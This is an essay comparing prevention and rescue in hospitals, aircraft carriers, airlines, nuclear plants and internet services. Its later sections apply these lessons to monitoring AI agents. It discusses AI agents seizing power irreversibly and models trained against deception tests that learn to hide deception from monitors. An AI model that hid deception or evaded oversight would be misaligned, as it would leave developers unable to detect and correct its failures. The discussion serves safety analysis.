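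Some researchers think MERIT's hospitals didn't use their teams enough. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital where long-term mortality fell after it introduced a team. That hospital prepared for twelve months and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. Acworth, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of introduction of a rapid response system*, cite a later analysis of MERIT in which each 10% increase in the proportion of early calls was associated with 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions, from a rate of about 11. But MERIT didn't randomly assign hospitals to call early, and hospitals where nurses call promptly are probably well run in other ways.

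### Why before-and-after studies look better

Most studies of rapid response teams compare a hospital's death rate before and after it set up a team, with no control group. Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies, 24 of this kind, and found 13% fewer hospital deaths among adults with a team (risk ratio 0.87, 95% CI 0.81–0.95). *Effectiveness of rapid response teams in reducing intrahospital cardiac arrests and deaths* (Rocha, Alcântara and colleagues, 2018) put the reduction at 15% but rated the evidence as low quality. Cochrane relied instead on four randomised trials with 455,226 patients and concluded, with low certainty, that these systems may make little or no difference to deaths.

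MERIT suggests one reason for the discrepancy. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial in hospitals both with and without the new team. Anyone who studied only the twelve hospitals with teams could have credited the teams with an improvement that also occurred in the other hospitals. Regression to the mean can also make teams look effective if hospitals tend to set them up after an unusually bad year.

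A team can also change which cardiac arrests researchers count. In Maharaj and colleagues' review, about 10% of team visits led to a new instruction not to resuscitate the patient. If such a patient's heart stops, nobody tries to restart it, and MERIT and some other studies leave the arrest out of their count. This may partly explain why the pooled studies show 35% fewer cardiac arrests but only 13% fewer deaths.

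A few studies with better comparisons are also favourable. Jung, Daurat and colleagues (2016), in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress*, followed four hospitals in Montpellier, one of which set up a team led by intensive-care specialists. Unexpected deaths at that hospital fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, while the rate in the other three barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.9. The hospital with the team also sent more patients to intensive care, and they were less ill on arrival, which would be expected if the team was reaching people earlier. However, only one hospital had a team, and it started with a higher death rate than the others.

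Acworth and colleagues studied a children's hospital in Brisbane where mortality had been level for 15 years. Mortality fell by about 40% within a year after the hospital introduced the team, and it stayed down. Because mortality had been level for so long, a gradual trend or a single bad year is unlikely to explain the fall, though something else may have changed at the same time.

Some of the randomised evidence is positive. Rocha and colleagues include a trial that randomised 16 wards of an English hospital and found that a critical care service for the wards almost halved the odds of death (odds ratio 0.52, 95% CI 0.32–0.85). But Maharaj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because its groups differed from the start.

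### Closer surveillance in African hospitals

After the survey of African hospitals, the same network of researchers tested whether closer surveillance could prevent some of the deaths on the wards. *Enhanced postoperative surveillance versus standard of care to reduce mortality* (Biccard, du Toit and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this trial, ASOS-2, for 28,892 patients in 332 hospitals across 28 countries. In 160 of the hospitals, staff identified high-risk patients using a simple score based on age, general health and type of operation. The other 172 hospitals gave all patients the usual care.

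The score identified patients who were more likely to die. It classed about a fifth of patients as high-risk, and 5.6% of them died, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The intervention hospitals were meant to give each high-risk patient as many of five measures as they could.

| Measure | High-risk patients who received it |
|---|---|
| More frequent observations by nurses | 84.1% |
| A guide at the bedside to common complications and their treatment | 78.8% |
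| A bed visible from the nursing station | 70.6% |
| A ward with a higher level of care than planned | 50.5% |
| Permission for relatives to stay on the ward | 42.2% |

In both groups, 1.3% of patients died (risk ratio 0.96, 95% CI 0.69–1.33). Among high-risk patients, 5.9% died in the intervention hospitals and 5.4% in the other hospitals (risk ratio 1.11, 95% CI 0.88–1.39). Biccard and colleagues had worried that moving nurses' attention to high-risk patients might harm other patients, but they found no sign of this.

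The researchers planned to include 64,200 patients in 642 hospitals, enough to detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.5%. Many hospitals never began, often because they couldn't get ethical approval or local support, and the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the trial at 45% of its target. Fewer patients died than expected, which made a difference in deaths even harder to detect.

Randomising whole hospitals also costs statistical power, because patients in the same hospital tend to fare alike. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

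1 + (M − 1) × ICC

where M is the average number of patients per hospital and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike their outcomes are. With 87 patients per hospital and an ICC of 0.009, the divisor is 1.77, so the 28,892 patients gave about as much information as 16,000 unrelated ones. A 25% reduction in deaths, the effect that the researchers had planned to detect, is still compatible with the overall result.

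For high-risk patients, the largest reduction within the confidence interval is smaller, at 12%. But that interval is hardly wider than it would be if outcomes didn't depend on the hospital, so it may be too narrow.

More than 95% of high-risk patients received at least one measure on the day of surgery and the day after, but only 64 of the 160 hospitals gave more than 80% of these patients both the bedside guide and another measure. Biccard and colleagues warn that staff, who knew which group they were in, may have overstated what they did.

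Interviews and questionnaires suggested some reasons. Clinicians didn't always trust the score when it contradicted their own judgement, nurses found the extra observations a burden, and 40% of respondents said they spent more time collecting data than delivering the measures. In hospitals that supplied staffing figures, a nurse typically looked after 8 patients by day and 12 by night.

The trial also added little capacity to treat the problems that nurses might find. Moving to a better ward would have helped, but only half of the high-risk patients were moved, and the median hospital had four intensive-care beds with ventilators. Biccard and colleagues couldn't measure whether surveillance led to more treatment, so they can't say whether it failed to find complications or found ones that staff had no means of treating.

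*Family supplemented patient monitoring after surgery (SMARTER)* (Hewitt-Smith, Bulamba and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a hospital in eastern Uganda that increased patient observations without adding nurses. Patients' relatives learned to measure pulse, breathing, oxygen level and alertness every four hours, and to call staff if a result crossed a set limit. Four wards with 1,395 patients switched to the new method one at a time, in random order. In roughly the first three days, the median patient had no complete set of measurements under usual care and three sets with relatives' help. The adjusted rate of measurement was 12.4 times as high with their help, but still far below the hospital's standard of six sets a day.

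The researchers designed this trial as a pilot to measure how often relatives took readings. Six of 718 patients died under usual care, and 12 of 677 died when relatives helped. The second group was older and had had more serious operations, because the pandemic changed who came to the hospital. After adjustment, the odds ratio for death was 1.32, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 14.7, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the readings raised or lowered the risk of death.

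The hospital often had 40 patients per nurse on its surgical wards and had no intensive care unit, ventilators or dialysis. Some complications need only antibiotics or a second operation, but a patient whose lungs were failing had little chance there, no matter how early a relative noticed. Hewitt-Smith and colleagues argue that better monitoring will save lives only if communication and treatment improve with it.

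### Warning scores and automated alerts

In richer countries, many hospitals use a score to detect deterioration. Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives up to 20 points for abnormal vital signs, and a score of 7 or more usually triggers an urgent review. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven studies and found 21% lower odds of death in hospitals that used the score. But 17 of the 20 studies in the review were before-and-after comparisons with no control group. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 reviews of such scores. The scores predicted deaths moderately well, but the evidence that using them prevents deaths was mixed.

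In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), an early trial of automated alerts, 10.4% of patients with an alert died, against 1.2% of those without one. The alerts identified patients at higher risk, but those patients were no less likely to die or to need intensive care when the system notified a nurse. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested sending the alerts directly to the rapid response team. Of 571 patients, 17.8% went to intensive care when the team received the alerts and 18.2% when the system hid them.

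A trial published in 2025 had a much better result. It tested a system called CONCERN. Nurses often sense trouble before a patient's vital signs change, and then check on the patient more often. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN's algorithm looks for these extra checks in the nurses' records and gives the whole care team a risk score every hour. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower.

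CONCERN's scores come from nurses' behaviour, so a nurse has usually noticed the problem already. The system may help mainly by getting others to respond. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how hard nurses find it to justify a worry when the vital signs still look normal, and a high score gives them something to show a doctor. The doctor then needs somewhere to send the patient. Liu, who summarised the trial for the medical digest JournalFeed, advised hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system. The result also needs repeating elsewhere, because the effect is so large and follows so many null results.

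Britain has tried to solve the same problem by letting anyone who is alarmed about a patient, including a relative, start an urgent clinical review. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* describes this policy, called Martha's Rule. The rule followed the death from sepsis of a 13-year-old girl whose family had raised concerns that staff didn't act on.

### A preventive measure for comparison

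Prevention programmes have had similar difficulties. Surgical teams read the surgical safety checklist aloud before and after an operation to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, have given antibiotics and have counted the sponges. The checklist is mainly preventive, although it also prompts the team to prepare for heavy bleeding. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced it in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). In their before-and-after study, which had no control group, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

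When a whole Canadian province adopted the checklist, the benefit nearly disappeared. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals during the three months before and after each hospital introduced it. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, and chance could explain both changes. This was also a before-and-after study, but it included ordinary hospitals as well as enthusiastic ones. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that many surgical teams weren't using the checklist, despite what their hospitals reported.

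A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals was more favourable. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% as surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. The randomised evidence that the checklist reduces complications is somewhat better than the evidence that rapid response teams reduce deaths, partly because complications are much more common, so a trial needs far fewer patients to detect a change in them. The disappointing trials of rescue are a poor argument for choosing prevention instead, since a prevention programme can also fail when hospitals adopt it half-heartedly.

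### What the null results mean for AI monitoring

Many AI developers also rely on software that monitors what a model or agent does and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Whether the hospital results should worry them depends on why the trials found so little effect.

The trials were certainly too small to rule out a useful benefit. If that is the whole explanation, closer monitoring may work, and a developer shouldn't abandon it just because serious incidents haven't become rarer. Such incidents are so infrequent that a year's count is weak evidence of whether monitoring works. Unlike hospitals, developers can cause failures on purpose. A company could have a test agent try to send out a confidential file, repeat this a few hundred times, and record how often and how quickly someone stops it.

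Poor delivery clearly mattered in MERIT, where staff often didn't call the team. The evidence that it mattered in ASOS-2 is weaker, because even the hospitals that delivered the measures more fully had no fewer deaths, though excluding the other hospitals made the comparison less precise. For an AI company, poor delivery would mean that the monitor is useful but people don't respond to it, perhaps because they have other work or have seen too many false alarms. The company would then do better to give someone time to deal with alerts than to buy a better monitor. It should also track the share of alerts that led to action in time, since the number of alerts doesn't measure this.

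The remaining possibility is that staff noticed the problem but couldn't do anything about it. This would fit the results from the Ugandan hospital and the alerts to nurses, as well as the better results in Montpellier, where a team could move patients to intensive care earlier. But it can't explain everything, because MERIT's hospitals had both a team and an intensive care unit, and alerts sent straight to a response team made no clear difference either. Detection could also improve. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common warning scores often catch fewer than a quarter of events. None of these trials varied detection and response separately in the same hospitals, so they can't show how much each contributes.

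If inability to act is the main problem, better monitoring alone helps very little. Suppose a monitor catches half of an agent's failures, and the person who gets the alert prevents the harm one time in ten, because they can file a report but can't suspend the agent. The company rescues 5% of failures. A perfect monitor would raise that to 10%. Keeping the old monitor and giving the person on duty the authority and tools to succeed nine times in ten would raise it to 45%.

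Software has one advantage over a hospital ward because an AI monitor can suspend the agent without waiting for anyone to read the alert, whereas a heart monitor's alarm can't treat the patient. A false alarm then interrupts a task, and somebody still has to undo whatever the agent did before it stopped.

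## Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and airline cockpits

In several of the hospital trials, the people who noticed a problem had little power to act on it, whereas the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier can halt all flying. Researchers reported this in the 1980s while studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They chose US Navy carriers, civil air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid.

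Some later writers hold that such organisations succeed because they recover well from errors. The title of Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, states a version of this idea. The idea is largely true of small errors, but much less true of the accidents these organisations fear most.

### Checks on the flight deck

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe what they saw while following two aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific. Their best example is the arresting gear, the cables and machinery that stop a landing jet. Before each landing, crews set its four engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight. If an engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear out the jet's hook, and if it is set for too light an aircraft, the jet can roll off the end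 of the deck into the sea.

The four engines are in different compartments and have separate teams, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. Two stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. Experienced listeners react almost at once to anything that departs from the routine, even though they don't follow every word.

By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier *Enterprise*. The landings required about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting that caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew thought perhaps six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million is wrong, goes uncorrected and has serious consequences. At that rate, a ship with as many landings as the *Enterprise* has a 37%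 chance of having no such errors, so the *Enterprise* was not necessarily better than the rest of the fleet.

One in a million is an estimate of p × q, the rate of wrong settings multiplied by the share that nobody corrects in time. Nobody knows either factor, because crews don't have to report a wrong setting that someone corrects in time. They might make one mistake in 1,000 settings and catch all but one in 1,000 of those mistakes, or they might make far fewer mistakes and catch a smaller share. Rochlin and colleagues credit the overlapping checks and the crew's knowledge of each other's jobs, which suggests that rescue matters a great deal, but they had no count of corrected errors to confirm this.

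A sailor who sees danger on deck has a duty to stop operations without asking a superior. Officers may later criticise the decision, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right. This removes one reason for the silence that hampered medical emergency teams. Even in the same navy, though, subordinates sometimes stay silent. APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, describes how the submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat, partly because a sonar operator and a technician didn't question their captain, although their job descriptions required it.

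Carrier crews must also train constantly, because almost the entire crew changes every forty months and half of the officers leave each year. Nearly everyone aboard is learning one job while teaching another, so many people can take over a colleague's work in an emergency. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover helps, since newcomers question routines and keep the crew from becoming complacent. But air traffic controllers are also very reliable and seldom change jobs, so high turnover can't be essential. The evidence for training is more direct. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment during the exercise that followed.

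Air traffic control depends more on distance. Controllers follow fixed rules with wide safety margins, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. The gap helps with both prevention and rescue, because it makes a collision less likely and gives a controller time to correct a wrong instruction before it causes harm.

These studies share a weakness with the hospital rankings, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Without a comparison group, they couldn't tell whether organisations with bad records also had overlapping checks and constant training. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, adds that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, which may not be typical of the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only part of a carrier's work.

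### Anticipation and resilience

The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five principles. *Mindful organizing in patients' contributions to primary care medication safety*, a study that applies the principles to health care, divides them into two groups, some for anticipating problems and others for containing them.

| Principle | What people do | Purpose |
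|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Look for ways in which an incident could occur | Anticipate |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look beyond the convenient explanation | Anticipate |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening now | Anticipate |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to deal with whatever goes wrong | Contain |
| Deference to expertise | Let those who know most decide, whatever their rank | Contain |

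Three of the five principles are about anticipation, but one of them, sensitivity to operations, includes the work of the listeners on the carrier, who detect errors that someone has already made. Detection is the first part of a rescue, so the number of anticipation principles doesn't show that safety comes mostly from prevention.

The distinction between anticipating and containing owes much to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, Wildavsky describes anticipation as an attempt by a central authority to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. He describes resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, such as an industry's ability to develop drugs quickly for new diseases. Rescue is broader than Wildavsky's resilience because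 it includes planned responses to foreseen failures, such as a wrongly set engine.

Wildavsky thought resilience the better strategy unless people know what will go wrong, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is necessary, and then act on this knowledge. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, reduces these conditions to two. Anticipation is preferable only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, prevention may do more harm than good or deprive society of benefits.

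Wildavsky (1979) wrote the letter *Trial Without Error* in response to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had happened days before. Wildavsky argues that possible dangers vastly outnumber those that materialise, so a society that tries to guard against all of them will have too little left to respond to the ones that do. It will also learn less, because people improve a technology by correcting its errors. But relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond, so Wildavsky calls for a balance that includes guarding in advance against the most likely or most serious dangers.

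Short accepts that people must take some risks to learn, but thinks Wildavsky's book carries the argument too far. Wildavsky reasoned that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, so the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many of these hazards already existed and that scientists discovered them through careful monitoring, some of it part of the preventive government activity that Wildavsky distrusted. Wildavsky's argument is also about total benefit and harm, with little about fairness to people who suffer from other people's experiments.

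Wildavsky also held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A market, for example, survives the bankruptcy of a company. This works only if one part's failure doesn't bring down the others, and Short points out that it may in large, closely connected systems.

### Events that must never happen

Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, who studied nuclear plants and electricity grids, noticed that some organisations treat certain events, such as a release of radiation or a collision between airliners, as never allowed to happen. These are called *precluded events*. Schulman (2021) explains that managers want a standard that holds every year, rather than an acceptably low probability of such an event, because a "hundred-year" accident could happen two years in a row by bad luck.

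To meet this standard, they work backwards from the accident to the errors that could cause it, and from those errors to the conditions that make them likely. These precursors include high temperatures, a broken backup pump, a noisy control room and distrust between departments. Operators try to avoid these conditions, and they stop work if they can't. A pilot might refuse to fly in doubtful weather, a controller might close a sector of airspace, or a reactor crew might shut down the plant because it is in a state nobody has analysed. They accept that some of these stoppages will prove unnecessary.

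This limits the claim that reliable organisations succeed by recovering. Nuclear operators aim to prevent meltdowns rather than clean up well after them, though they often recover from conditions that could lead to one. Whether those recoveries count as prevention or rescue depends on whether we call the meltdown or the earlier condition the failure.

Suppose a reactor leaves its safe operating range twice a year, and its crew fails to bring it back or shut it down once in 10,000 times. On average, it has a serious accident every 5,000 years. If leaving the safe range counts as the failure, the rate of failed rescue, q, is 0.01% and the plant is superb at rescue. If the accident counts as the failure, the failure rate, p, is tiny, q may be close to 100%, and the plant is superb at prevention, even though the control room performs identically in both cases. The evidence supports rescue at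 an early stage, while the error is still small and reversible.

People who work in such organisations seem to think about both anticipating errors and responding to them afterwards. In *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of a large defence organisation about how they class an error as a near miss or an accident, and the answers moved between these two approaches. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) observes that the nuclear industry keeps learning, forgetting and relearning that it needs both anticipation and resilience when it responds to precursors.

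Stopping work is expensive, but the organisations that Schulman describes have unusual backing when they do it. The public dreads their worst accidents all the time, not only after one has happened, so regulators and funders support a shutdown. The organisations handle lesser harms, such as slips and falls at a nuclear plant, much as any other employer does.

### Errors on ordinary flights

Airlines have the best data on how often small errors occur and what follows from them. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit of a scheduled flight and records the crew's errors and how the crew responds. Crews take part on condition that the airline won't use the results against them, because pilots who feared punishment would behave better than usual while being watched. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) explains that the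 method starts from the premise that crews make errors every day, and that how they manage those errors matters more than the fact that they make them.

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports the results of 25 audits from 2002 to 2006. It defines an "undesired aircraft state" as a crew-caused situation that clearly reduces the safety margin, such as the wrong speed or a turn onto the wrong runway.

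| Observations on 4,532 flights | Result |
|---|---|
| Flights with at least one crew error | about 80% |
| Errors per flight, on average | about 3 |
| Errors that the crew missed or left alone | about 45% |
| Errors that led to another error | 6% |
| Errors that led directly to an undesired aircraft state | 19% |
| Flights with an undesired aircraft state | about one third |

Crews responded to about 55% of the errors, while about 75% had no consequences. Even if every error they responded to ended well, another 20% were harmless without any response. For example, forgetting a routine callout on a clear day usually does no harm. The 75% figure therefore overstates how often crews rescued the situation, and some of the errors that were harmless without a response could have consequences at a busier airport or in worse weather.

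The type of error also strongly affects whether it has consequences. Half of all errors were procedural, such as a skipped checklist item, but these made up less than a quarter of the errors with consequences. Errors in handling the aircraft were a third of the total and three quarters of those with consequences. These shares imply that roughly 56% of handling errors had consequences, compared with about 12% of procedural ones. A likely reason is that a wrong control input changes the aircraft's path immediately, while the crew can still complete a skipped checklist item a minute later.

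Even an undesired state almost never ends in a crash. The audits recorded 2,589 of them, or 0.57 per flight. If an airline had one accident per million flights and every accident began with such a state, about one state in 570,000 would lead to an accident. Merritt and Klinect advise crews to correct the aircraft first and look for the cause later. For example, if the autopilot is heading for the wrong runway, the pilots should switch it off and fly the approach by hand before working out what they typed wrong.

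Crews don't always use a remedy they have. On 5% of flights the aircraft was outside its prescribed limits as it came in to land. The standard response is to break off and try again, but crews did so in only 5% of these cases, or about 11 of some 227 flights. In the others they knew they were outside the limits and landed anyway. Continental Airlines reported 70% fewer approaches outside the limits four years after a 1996 audit led it to change its training. This is another before-and-after result without a control group, but it suggests that an airline can change the habit.

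"Error" is defined broadly in these audits, and the count depends on how closely the observers look. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that one airline's first audit found errors on 94% of flights, and up to 20 on a single flight. Those high counts may reflect sloppier crews or stricter observers. Comparisons between types of flight are more reliable. The Foundation also reports that flights on which crews deliberately broke more rules faced about as many outside threats as others, but had more mismanaged errors and undesired states. Merritt and Klinect found that crews who monitored each other well usually made fewer errors and handled more of them successfully. The same cockpit habits therefore seem to lower both p and q, although careful crews may simply be better at both.

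### Perrow's objection and Sagan's

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of skill would be enough to prevent accidents. Their parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and they are also tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, explains that in a tightly coupled system, a process must finish within a certain period once it has started. A fault then spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because the system's design makes one likely sooner or later.

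Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts how the reactor lost cooling water and emergency pumps began to replace it. The operators saw pressure rising in one part of the system and turned the pumps down, as some experts had advised. But pressure in the core was falling, and the core needed the water. Their prompt response to a real signal made the accident worse. In the harm formula, a failed rescue leaves the loss at L, but a mistaken one can increase it.

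Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at about 9% of its capacity, which gave them time to find the faulty valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at the company that built both reactors then wrote a memo asking it to warn its other customers. The memo passed between departments, and discussion of it ended at a water cooler, where one man said something like "it's okay" and the other wasn't sure what he meant. The company sent the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

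A successful rescue had thus exposed the fault, but p did not change. Schulman counts Three Mile Island among the accidents that better communication would have prevented, because people ignored or failed to pass on what somebody already knew. Perrow answers that the memo looks important only in hindsight. American nuclear plants sent their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the manager who neglected the memo had other safety work that seemed more urgent. Settling the question would require knowing how many equally alarming memos people ignored without an accident following.

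Perrow made an exception for air traffic control, where better organisation and technology had reduced both the complexity and the coupling. This is probably the best reply to his pessimism, because it shows that engineers can change the properties that make recovery fail, though doing so may involve a trade-off. Perrow notes that loosely connected organisations absorb shocks well but also make warnings less likely to get through, as happened with the memo.

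In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found a long series of near misses, despite strict discipline, many backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident. He argued that backups can create new dangers, and that people who fear blame hide errors that others could learn from.

*On nuclear weapons and complex systems* (2014) retells an episode of this kind from 1980. The command that watches for missile attacks on North America constantly sent a test message over its communication lines as a safety check. The message had the form of an attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty computer chip filled in other numbers, and officers elsewhere saw a Soviet attack on their screens. They checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing, and concluded that the alarm was false. Engineers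 replaced the chip for 46 cents and rewrote the test message so that it no longer mentioned missiles.

The high-reliability researchers replied that they had set out to explain how some organisations have so few accidents, and had never promised that any could avoid them for ever. Their supporters can add that each near miss ended in a recovery, but a record of rare events is weak evidence of the odds. If a country has had 20 comparable near misses and no nuclear war, the chance of war in each could still have been as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The same calculation for the million settings on the *Enterprise* gives an upper limit of three losses per million. Sailors practise recovery thousands of times a year, so they can show that it works.

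### Artificial general intelligence and the need for understanding

Schulman warns against applying these lessons to other kinds of organisation. High-reliability organisations run mature technologies whose physics they understand, and they repeat the same operations for decades. They know what counts as an error. They don't do research and development, where a project can fail many times and still succeed. By this description, a company that trains new AI models is close to the opposite of a high-reliability organisation.

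Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised people worried about extinction for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering professions. Achiam wanted specifications hundreds of pages long, with error tolerances for each area of use.

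Byrnes's former colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, such as a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They used a model to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, then checked the model against many test measurements, so that a mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked.

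Byrnes argues that none of this is possible for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can write the specification. But such systems too will have to behave well the first time they could seize power irreversibly, because there will be no second attempt. He therefore concludes that this kind of engineering is necessary for AGI and that nobody yet knows how to do it.

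Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AI must not do, because a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions and nobody can engineer a system that reliably follows their spirit. He also rejects the hope that gradual progress will let developers learn by trial and error, just as testing a nuclear bomb with a tenth of the power doesn't make the full-sized one safe if it might ignite the atmosphere.

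Several readers disagreed with parts of this. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of hack. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at speed in cold rain. Another reader pointed out that a data centre would run many AI systems, so engineers could build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. That depends on the parts failing independently. The carrier's four engines have separate teams, but copies of the same model could share blind spots. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 0.1%, while three copies with the same blind spots could still miss 10%.

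Another comment proposed carefully specifying the unwanted outcomes and the states that could lead to them, which is close to Schulman's method. Developers can already do part of this. For example, they can treat an agent obtaining a password it shouldn't have as a precursor and suspend the agent when that happens, without understanding how the model thinks. But if the dangerous condition is a change in the model's aims, developers have no way to measure it.

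Developers may even lose some of the ways they now have to detect failures. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025) distinguishes evident failures, such as a large refinery leak, from hidden ones, such as a stuck emergency valve that goes unnoticed until someone needs it. The essay presents the personal view of its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and fears that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. A model trained to pass the tests that catch it deceiving people may become more honest, or it may only learn to deceive in ways the tests don't catch.

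The two effects can occur together. Suppose a model deceives its users 100 times in a million tasks and monitoring detects 80 of these cases. Training eliminates 60 of the 80 and teaches the model to hide another 15. The developer now sees only 5 cases, 94% fewer than before. The error rate has also fallen, from 100 to 40 per million tasks, but undetected cases have risen from 20 to 35, and developers cannot rescue failures they have not detected. They can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, though a model might learn to recognise those too.

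The essay then compares the risk from AI with the risks other industries accept. At a well-run refinery, the accepted chance of any single source killing one person is about 1 in 10,000 per year. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. For extinction caused by AI, the essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5–10%. The author acknowledges that the comparison with annual risks is loose, because the survey figure is based on opinion rather than a record of failures and covers the whole field over an unstated period. Even a large error in the estimate wouldn't close the gap.

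The author recommends mitigation for problems such as economic disruption, but doubts that anyone could mitigate a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. An international ban on building superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and heavy investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of 10. If these rough guesses are right, a risk of 5–10% would fall to between 0.005% and 0.1%, still at least 17 times Compton's limit.

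MIRI's author and Byrnes both argue from cases in which the first serious failure is also the last. Judging by the carriers, when people survive their failures, they can develop a practice before they understand it. No single person knows how the whole ship works. When the Navy replaced propeller planes with jets after 1946, it had no manuals for fitting them into the old routines, and crews worked out how to do it at sea. Rochlin and colleagues call the written procedures a "book of historical errors". They expected the Soviet navy, then fitting out its first large carrier, to need several training periods of two or three years each and to lose some lives in training.

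Overlapping checks, authority to stop and constant practice therefore require many survivable errors and enough time to learn from them, but not a complete theory of the technology. An AI agent that files invoices can supply plenty of errors. Time is scarcer, because a developer that replaces the model every few months has to learn the system again, as a carrier's crew has to relearn the ship after it leaves the shipyard. The Navy qualifies the deck for single aircraft before gradually increasing the traffic. A developer could similarly give each new model few permissions at first and add more as its record grows. This would reveal ordinary mistakes, but a good record with few permissions can't establish how the model would behave once it had enough power to prevent anyone from revoking them.

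## Internet services built for fast repair

Unlike aircraft carriers, which repeat the same operations for decades, internet companies constantly change their software and introduce new faults. In 2002, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley proposed making fast recovery the main design goal for such services, an approach they called recovery-oriented computing. Patterson, Brown and colleagues complained in *Recovery Oriented Computing* that computers had become about ten thousand times faster in twenty years but still crashed constantly. In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, Fox described hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". Companies at the time advertised 99.999% availability, but well-managed servers achieved between 99% and 99.9%, leaving users without service for 8 to 80 hours a year.

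### The availability formula

Fox's argument starts from a standard formula for the share of time that a service works:

availability = MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR)

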